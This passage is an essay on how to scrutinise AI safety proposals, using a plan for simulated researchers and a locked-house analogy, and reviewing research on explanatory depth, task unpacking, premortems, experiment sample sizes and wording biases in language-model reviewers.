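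Searle answered by changing a different feature. He imagined the man memorizing the rulebook and doing all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, who still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle didn't think a system as big as the Library of Congress could attach meanings to the symbols either.

Neither change settled the argument, but they showed that, at least for Searle, the conclusion didn't depend on the size of the rulebook or on the room. The real disagreement was over how symbols get their meaning, and whether a whole system can understand something that none of its parts understands.

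Dennett's general remedy, which he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is to "turn all the knobs" on such a story by varying its details. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* explains that a well-made story shouldn't be too sensitive to changes that look irrelevant. If a small change reverses the verdict, the reviewer has to decide whether that detail matters and whether the original plan has anything like it.

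### Changing the locked house one feature at a time

There are several possible objections to Armstrong's house, so a panel that rejects it may not know which one was decisive. Changing a single feature can help separate them.

| Change to the house | Objection it should weaken | Would the same change work in a simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 residents instead of 12 | One quarrel could split the whole group | Yes, with enough computing power |
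| A letter from an outside critic every week | Nobody outside can correct the group's mistakes | Not if the simulation is fast |
| An unlocked door | The plan imprisons people | Only if people who leave have somewhere to go |

If the letters change the panel's verdict, the house example reveals a serious problem with the simulation. At a thousand times normal speed, weekly letters would arrive 19 subjective years apart, so a ten-year project would probably end before the first one came. Pausing the simulation to wait for each letter would make it much slower.

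Speed, however, removes another objection, that the simulation's information would be stale. That flaw comes from the house, where the newest book in the library is ten years out of date when the residents leave. A fast simulation would finish in less than four days, so its library would be less than four days behind the outside world.

Unlocking the door separates objections to the imprisonment from doubts about the research. If a panel then approves the house, it was probably objecting to the imprisonment, and may have had no view on whether the residents would do good research.

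It also helps to change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as moving the house from an industrial estate to a pleasant island. Nothing in the simulation plan corresponds to the house's surroundings. If the panel is much more favourable after the move, the gloomy setting partly influenced its first verdict.

Changing one feature at a time can miss how the features interact. Outside letters might matter a great deal to a group of 12 but very little to a group of 300, whose members can criticize one another. Two settings for each of the three features give eight possible houses, few enough to describe on a page. Different panel members should read different versions, because people who read several in a row may adjust later answers to match earlier ones, as the philosophers did with the boxcar.

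None of these changes would reveal a danger that the simulation has and houses don't, such as repeated restarts. A reviewer who ends up picturing 300 contented volunteers on an island could easily approve the simulation too quickly.

### Patchable and recurring flaws

A critic who dislikes a plan can choose the worst possible version of it. For example, the critic might give the twelve residents only one kitchen and a cook who hates them all. These are real flaws in that house, but the author could remove them with one sentence and a little money. An objection this easy to answer is almost no evidence about whether the plan would work.

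Authors can make the opposite mistake and assume that because every flaw has some repair, the plan is sound. A simple test distinguishes flaws that stay repaired from those that come back:

1. Describe the flaw without mentioning details that the critic invented.
2. Ask somebody who wants the plan to work to make the cheapest repair.
3. Keep that repair, and look for the same problem elsewhere in the new version.
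4. Repeat this a few times, checking that the plan still delivers what it was meant to.

The quarrels over cooking are easy to fix. Two more kitchens would end them, and the researchers could still write their report. Nobody outside can tell whether the report is right, though, and that is harder to fix. The author might ask present-day experts to check it, but the plan exists because those experts couldn't solve the original problem themselves. A second simulated group could check the first, but then somebody would have to decide whether to believe the second group. Acting only on recommendations that outsiders can test would mean giving up on moral questions.

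The plan is attractive because its answers go beyond what outsiders could work out, but that also makes them hard to check, so this flaw keeps returning. Finding such a reason is better evidence that a flaw can't be fixed than counting failed repairs, since three failures may only mean that nobody has thought of a fourth idea. Another bad sign is a repair that undoes an earlier one. For example, allowing visitors makes the residents less lonely but lets them recruit an ally outside, and banning visitors again brings back the loneliness.

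A recurring flaw needn't be fatal. Banks have never prevented all theft by employees, but audits and divided responsibilities keep it small enough for them to stay in business. The reviewer still has to ask how much of the problem remains after the best repair, and how much the plan can tolerate. A plan that lets one group's report decide humanity's future may not survive a single serious mistake.

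### The case for leaving details out

Sometimes the added people and buildings hide the main problem. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gave the example of someone who has a Jupiter-sized computer connected to robotic factories and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. This goal is far simpler than human welfare, and computing power isn't a constraint, but Soares wrote that nobody knew how to write the program.

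Yudkowsky calls this method unbounded analysis. Someone with unlimited computing power can do anything that someone with a laptop can do, by leaving the rest of the power unused. So if no program would work with unlimited computing power, none would work on a laptop, and faster hardware alone can't solve the problem. A concrete version would distract from this argument. A panel could spend all day on how to cool a computer the size of Jupiter, succeed, and be no closer to a program whose goal is to make diamonds.

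Chess is an example of a successful analysis of this kind. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game. He calculated that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but the idea reduced the problem to finding good moves with less computation. Soares argued that people didn't have even an impractically slow program for the diamonds.

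Yudkowsky defends the method in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people build rockets without understanding orbits. A researcher is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. A sceptic keeps raising practical matters, such as the weather and rocket design. The researcher does not plan to fire any cannonballs, but if nobody can solve even this simplified problem, nobody understands how to aim a rocket at the Moon.

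Rewriting Newton's cannonball thought experiment as a physical plan would produce plenty of valid criticism that wouldn't help anyone discover how orbits work. For example, the ball would have to travel at nearly 8 kilometres a second, which no cannon of the time could have managed, and the air would slow it and might burn it up.

The argument from the giant computer is a strong defence when the extra power helps only the person carrying out the plan. If it also makes the AI a more dangerous opponent, a plan could fail in the idealized case and still succeed in practice. Nearly all the encryption that protects online banking, for example, would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it works well because real attackers have limited computing power. A safety plan may likewise work against an AI that can't search for every possible loophole.

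A simplified problem may also leave out the hard part. We know the cannonball problem kept it, because physicists later worked out orbits and could then account for air resistance. AI companies have built very capable systems without solving the diamond problem, so a solution wasn't necessary for building them. People still disagree about whether something like it is needed to control much more capable systems.

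A reviewer can assume ideal conditions to criticize a simulation plan as well as to defend it. If outsiders couldn't tell whether the group's moral conclusions were right even with perfect copies of people, free computing power and kind operators, better engineering won't fix that part of the plan. This objection is stronger than one about the layout of the simulated house, which the author can answer by redesigning it. Assuming ideal conditions makes a failure more informative but a success less so, because a simulation that works with perfect copies and kind operators may fail if either is missing.

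### Proofs of concept and plans for use

Much unfair criticism comes from treating a proof of concept as a plan, when it is meant to show that something is possible under stated conditions. A fair criticism of Shannon's chess machine would identify a position in which its method gives the wrong move. Its running time of 10⁹⁰ years makes the machine impractical but doesn't refute the proof of concept.

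Christiano's definition of an AI's goal, which imagines one person with unlimited time, belongs in the same category. Picturing that person locked in an office is a fair way to check whether the definition avoids an obvious disaster, but objections about practical details such as rent or heating would be irrelevant.

Authors don't always make clear which kind of proposal they are offering, and some may not have decided. A reviewer can ask what should happen next if everybody accepts the proposal. If the next step is another paper or a small experiment, the proposal is a proof of concept. If the next step involves hiring people, releasing a model or spending less on other safety work, the proposal needs particular people, machines and hours.

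The standard a paper should meet can change after publication, depending on how it is used. Suppose a company cites a paper on simulated researchers to justify training a more powerful AI, arguing that the simulated group will solve the safety problem in time. The paper may have been a reasonable thought experiment, but the company is relying on it as a plan. The company should then have to say who will build the simulator, when it will be ready, and what the company will do if it isn't.

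## Whether concretization improves criticism, and how to test a review panel

Spelling out a plan could make reviewers less confident in it, help them list more flaws, or help them make better decisions. These effects don't have to go together. A panel might lose confidence in a ten-year simulation without being able to say what is wrong with it, or list twenty flaws and still approve it. Psychologists have mostly measured confidence, sometimes counted objections, and seldom checked whether decisions improved.

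### Explaining how something works

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

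In 2010, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed a construal-level explanation: people think too abstractly when they judge how well they understand a mechanism, so the illusion should shrink when they think concretely. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the confusion. Somebody pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a reviewer might feel that a simulation plan makes sense because its purpose, giving researchers more time, is clear. The explanation doesn't depend on psychological distance making thought abstract, so the failed replications of that effect don't refute it, though it dates from the same period of research.

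Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether people's opinions change when they realize they understand a policy less well than they thought. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a national flat tax, and explained how two of them would work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7 after they explained the policies. Among those who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the extremity of those opinions also fell, from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against).

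Someone who has just given a poor explanation may feel obliged to sound less sure when asked again. To control for this, the researchers had another group give opinions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, compared with the first group's initial 1.41. The difference (d of about 0.29) was only just statistically significant.

The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with giving reasons for one's opinion of it. Among the 112 people analysed, only those who explained how the policy works became more moderate. In the third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had given reasons.

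The effect on opinions did not replicate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment (with 306 and 405 people) and one of the third (with 343). Explaining a policy again lowered people's sense of understanding it, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a page in FORRT's replication atlas, records another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

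The replications were about three or four times as large as the originals, so they deserve more weight. If a chair asks panel members to explain how the operators would pause a simulation, some will probably realize they don't know, but they may still vote the same way.

But moderation is a poor measure of good judgement. Someone who rightly rejects a bad plan has no reason to moderate their view, and someone who discovers a gap in their understanding might ask the author an excellent question without changing their vote. None of these experiments counted the questions people asked or the flaws they found. Crawford and Ruscio confirmed that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it, so a chair should ask "How would this work?" before "Why do you support it?"

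### Breaking a task into parts

Kruger and Evans (2004) tried to correct the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take. In one of their experiments, described in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. People's estimates in these studies were too short to begin with, so the longer ones were more accurate.

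That leaves open whether unpacking a task improves judgement or only makes estimates larger. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Bigger Not Better*, distinguished these possibilities by asking people to predict their own spending. Some listed their expected expenses before predicting and others afterwards. The table gives average amounts in dollars.

| What people predicted | Prediction without a list | Actual spending | Prediction after a list | Actual spending |
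|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week (later study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing expenses corrected people's predictions of their spending over a week, which were otherwise much too low. For a weekend or a single event, where people already guessed fairly well, listing made them guess too high. It also didn't help distinguish big spenders from small ones. In the first study, which analysed only 64 people, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.77 without a list and 0.58 with one. People bought only about half of the things they had listed. Listing changed their predictions without changing their confidence in them.

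A panel that breaks a simulation plan into its parts should therefore expect its cost estimate to rise, whether or not the first estimate was too low. The first estimate for an ambitious technical project probably was too low, but a longer list of parts isn't evidence of that.

The choice of parts also affects estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were lower when the question mentioned adding italics and bold, which is quick, than when it mentioned no parts. They were highest when it mentioned special phonetic characters, though not significantly higher than with no parts mentioned. A planner who writes that the team will "recruit volunteers, buy computers and complete the other preparations" could make the project sound quicker than if they had listed nothing.

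Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, review other attempts and find mixed results. Making a detailed plan has sometimes made people more optimistic, probably because they plan for success. Asking them to think of obstacles has lengthened their estimates in some studies and not in others. Unpacking also seems to work less well for tasks in the distant future, which Moher examined in a 2012 thesis, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*. If so, it may be less useful for reviewing a plan for emulated researchers in 2060.

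Forecasts based on how long similar projects took have a better record, where similar projects exist. Wiese and colleagues tested another method, planning backwards from the finished task. Across four experiments, backward planners predicted later completion times than forward planners. In the one experiment that recorded when people actually finished, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased. A reviewer of the simulation plan would start with the board acting on the report and ask what has to happen just before that. Someone has to check the report, so before the simulation ends, the project has to find people who can judge it.

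### Assuming the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team leader announces that the team's project has failed spectacularly, although it hasn't started. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the members then take turns reading one aloud. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article.

*The premortem*, a review of the technique, calls the research on it thin. Klein's article cites only one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the study did not assess whether the extra reasons were any good.

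Other experiments measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. According to *The premortem*, imagining failure lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), students evaluated a university's plan for handling a security breach. Their confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task (d = 0.81). This estimate is rough because the 53 students were split among three groups, with about 18 in each.

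Lower confidence may not last. When the students in Veinott and colleagues' study then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. That is reasonable if the solutions work, but a panel could also persuade itself to accept a simulation plan by finding a plausible fix for every failure it had imagined.

An experiment that Gallop and Bischoff published in 2016, also described in *The premortem*, is the closest anybody has come to measuring scrutiny. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams did a premortem and the others brainstormed. Experts who didn't know which method each team had used then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and proposed more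 effective changes to the plan. They were also better at naming risks that people had missed in the historical case the exercise was based on.

This result is encouraging because it compares the risks with something that really happened. But 101 people make only about twenty teams, and a premortem differs from brainstorming in more than its level of detail. Gallop's thesis on the technique, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, argues that declaring the project a failure makes it safe for colleagues to criticize one another. If that is the main benefit, a premortem might work just as well on a vaguely worded plan, and rewriting the plan more concretely would be a separate improvement.

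Premortems can also direct people's attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball results, picked fantasy football teams, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure again reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more to improve their results than those who hadn't imagined failure. The author of a simulation plan might likewise think of a computer chip shortage before considering that the group of researchers was badly chosen, so someone other than the author should also run a premortem.

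### An experiment with four groups

Testing Armstrong's remark directly requires varying the amount of detail in the plan separately from whether the researchers live in a simulation or a house. Four groups of reviewers would each read one of the four resulting versions, assigned at random.

| | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Safety researchers work in a simulation for ten years, and a board acts on their report. | Safety researchers work in an isolated house for ten years, and a board acts on their report. |
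| Full | The same, with the number of researchers, their voting rule, their library, and the operators' powers | The same details, with staff in place of operators |

Every fact in one full version needs a counterpart in the other. For example, the sedatives stood for the operators' power over the researchers' minds.

The averages below are invented, but they show how to read the results.

| Valid flaws found on average | Sparse simulation | Sparse house | Full simulation | Full house |
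|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detail matters | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| The word "simulation" matters until the details are there | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The word matters even with equal detail | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Armstrong compared two sparse plans, so he would expect one of the last two patterns. If the middle pattern appeared, a panel could simply ask the author for more detail about the simulation. If the last appeared, the panel would also need the house version, because reviewers would still miss flaws in a fully described simulation. The first pattern would mean that vague plans do escape criticism but that Armstrong was wrong about the house.

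The versions must match in other ways. A full description is longer, so the sparse ones need padding that reveals nothing about how the plan works, such as the history of the organization proposing it. All four should have the same author, because reviewers may trust a famous laboratory more. They should also sound equally attractive, which separate raters can check beforehand. Otherwise the experiment could repeat the mistake that gave the 78-lab replication its one reversed result.

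Counting valid flaws is the hardest part. The coders who judge the reviewers' comments shouldn't know which version each reviewer read, so someone has to first replace "house" and "simulation" with a neutral word like "site". Two coders should work separately, merge comments that make the same point, and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

The researchers also need a list of flaws that apply to both media, such as the risk that twelve people may talk one another into the same mistake. Complaints about a broken food hatch apply only to the house. If such complaints counted, the physical version would seem to improve scrutiny just because it has more parts that can break. The researchers should report them separately, and should also report invalid objections, since a reviewer who writes forty complaints will probably find a few real flaws by luck.

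Reviewers should answer separate questions about approval and confidence, because they may reject the plan with great certainty or approve it while feeling very unsure. They should all give a verdict before being asked to list flaws, since that request may itself lower approval. Testing several plans would also help, in case the result comes from a quirk of one plan.

### How many reviewers the test needs

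The number of reviewers depends on *d*, the size of the difference the experimenter hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. The table applies this to the four groups, with slight rounding.

| True difference (d) | People per group | Total for four groups | Total to test whether detail changes the effect of the medium |
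|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 0.08 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The last column is for testing whether the gap between house and simulation differs between the sparse and full versions. Each gap has its own sampling error, so detecting a difference of size *d* between them takes twice as many people.

An effect of 0.5 would be about as large as those in the pitch experiments. Imagining next year instead of tomorrow had an effect of 0.08 in the 78-lab replication, and few fields could provide the 10,000 specialists needed to test for an effect that small.

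A panel of 20 has little chance of detecting even a moderate effect. If it is split into two groups of ten, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least about 1.3. If the number of flaws each person finds has a standard deviation of 2, this means one group would have to find about 2.6 more flaws on average than the other.

A small panel that gets a significant result will probably exaggerate the effect, as the small early experiments on psychological distance seem to have done. With ten people per group and a true effect of 0.3, the panel will get a significant result about one time in ten, and its estimate of the effect will then be at least three times too large.

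#### Showing each reviewer both versions

The experiment needs far fewer people if each person reads both versions, because a thorough reviewer tends to be thorough with either. If *r* is the correlation between the numbers of flaws a person finds in the two versions, the experiment needs about 16(1 − r)/d² people. If *r* and *d* are both 0.5, that is 32 people, compared with 128 if two separate groups each read one version.

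Despite the saving, a reviewer's response to the second version no longer shows how an abstract description affects a fresh reader. A reviewer who notices in the house version that nobody can leave will look for the same problem in the simulation. People may also try to be consistent, as the philosophers seemed to be with the boxcar cases, or guess the purpose of the experiment and give the answers they think the experimenter wants.

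A compromise is to use two unrelated plans, so that nobody reads both versions of the same plan. Half the reviewers read a sparse simulation plan and a full plan for a committee of emulated people, and the other half read a full simulation plan and a sparse committee plan. Reviewers could still learn from the full plan to ask detailed questions about the sparse one, so the experimenter should vary the order and check whether the results hold for the first plan each person read.

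### What a small panel can do instead

A panel of 20 can use the two versions to find more flaws, even if it can't measure the effect of concretization. Half its members read the abstract version and half read the concrete one, and everyone lists the flaws they find before any discussion. The panel then combines the lists and checks each flaw against the original plan. This works whichever version is better, and the only extra work is writing the second version.

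Practice plans with known flaws would show how much the panel misses. If the chair writes a plan with ten serious flaws and the members find four between them, they should be cautious about any real plan in which they find only a few. The test may be unrealistic, though, because planted flaws are usually ones that somebody already knew how to look for.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one half of the panel finds 8 valid flaws, the other half finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. The first half has caught 5 of the second half's 10, so its 8 flaws are perhaps half of the total. That suggests 16 flaws, of which the panel has found 13. The real total is probably higher if both halves read the same version, since obvious flaws are likely to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither. If the halves read different versions, that alone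 may reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

Panels can also accumulate evidence over time. If a panel of 20 people reviews ten plans a year and assigns the versions at random each time, it will have 200 reviews by the end of the year. These are weaker evidence than 200 reviews by different people, but much stronger evidence than the reviews from one meeting. Several panels could use the same scoring rules and combine their records.

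### Language models as reviewers

Language models can provide the large samples that human panels lack, and people already use them to review research. But the models' verdicts also depend on wording.

The best evidence comes from *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). A language model rewrote 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, each in a confident style and a cautious style, keeping the methods and results the same. Six other models reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21% of the papers it accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% it accepted only the cautious one.

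The differences in average score were mostly modest, from about 0.1 to 0.8 on a 10-point scale, and repeated reviews of an identical paper also varied. The cautious versions were also unusually cautious, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reader could reasonably take so much hedging as a sign of weak evidence. In further tests on three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three gave. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a similar test with five model reviewers, in which assertive claims of novelty generally raised scores and cautious ones lowered them.

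A model can share this bias and still agree well with people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the conference's human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.88 compared with 0.84), yet confident wording affected it more than it affected most of the other models. Comparing a model's scores with human scores therefore wouldn't be enough to reveal the bias.

Confident wording differs from abstract wording, and none of these experiments used safety plans. But a vague plan is easy to state confidently because it contains few details that could be wrong. For example, "The simulated researchers will solve the problem" sounds more confident than a page of conditions under which they might.

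Models can also miss real flaws. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, introduced faults into the logic connecting papers' results to their conclusions and found no significant effect on the automatic reviews. Models have improved greatly since August 2025, so the best ones may now catch such faults. A panel can test a current model on its practice plans with planted flaws.

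#### Wording the question

A model's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on the plan it reviews. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, using pairs of instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It subtracted each model's disagreement with itself on identical instructions, so that random variation wouldn't count as an effect of wording. Rewording changed verdicts on all four kinds of task. The effect was largest when models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as large as when they chose between two answers.

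*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small ten-question test in which two equivalent sets of instructions led to different majority verdicts on several questions. Taking the majority answer from many runs of one prompt therefore doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording.

Leading questions cause errors even when there is a clear right answer. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that wording pushes models towards particular wrong answers in simple comparisons of numbers. A panel should therefore ask both "Is this simulation safe?" and "Is this simulation dangerous?", since the two questions may get contradictory answers about the same plan. Asking for a list of flaws would be more useful than asking for a score from 1 to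 10, because people can check each flaw.

#### Using models in the four-group experiment

If a model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, an experimenter can give it all four plans without the carryover that spoils this design with people. For short plans, even 2,500 sessions per version would be affordable.

Those sessions would measure one model's bias very precisely, but they would not be equivalent to 2,500 reviewers. Using several models helps less than it seems to, because models from one company share much of their training. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this by grouping models by company, two of their four main claims no longer held. The result also would not show how human specialists respond to the word "simulation". It could still help researchers design the human experiment, for example by showing that one of the four versions is confusing.

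Models are more promising for finding possible flaws in a plan than for voting on it. A panel could have two models from different companies read both versions of a plan and list what might go wrong. The panel itself would then decide which flaws are real. A model's biased verdict would matter less this way, though a model biased toward confident plans may also list fewer flaws in them.

The panel's members should write their own lists before reading the models' lists, or they may consider only what the models included. They should also try to explain the plan without help. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that people may believe they already know things they could easily find out by asking an AI. A member who has read a model's fluent account of how the simulation's operators would be kept in check may feel no need to work out who could stop them.
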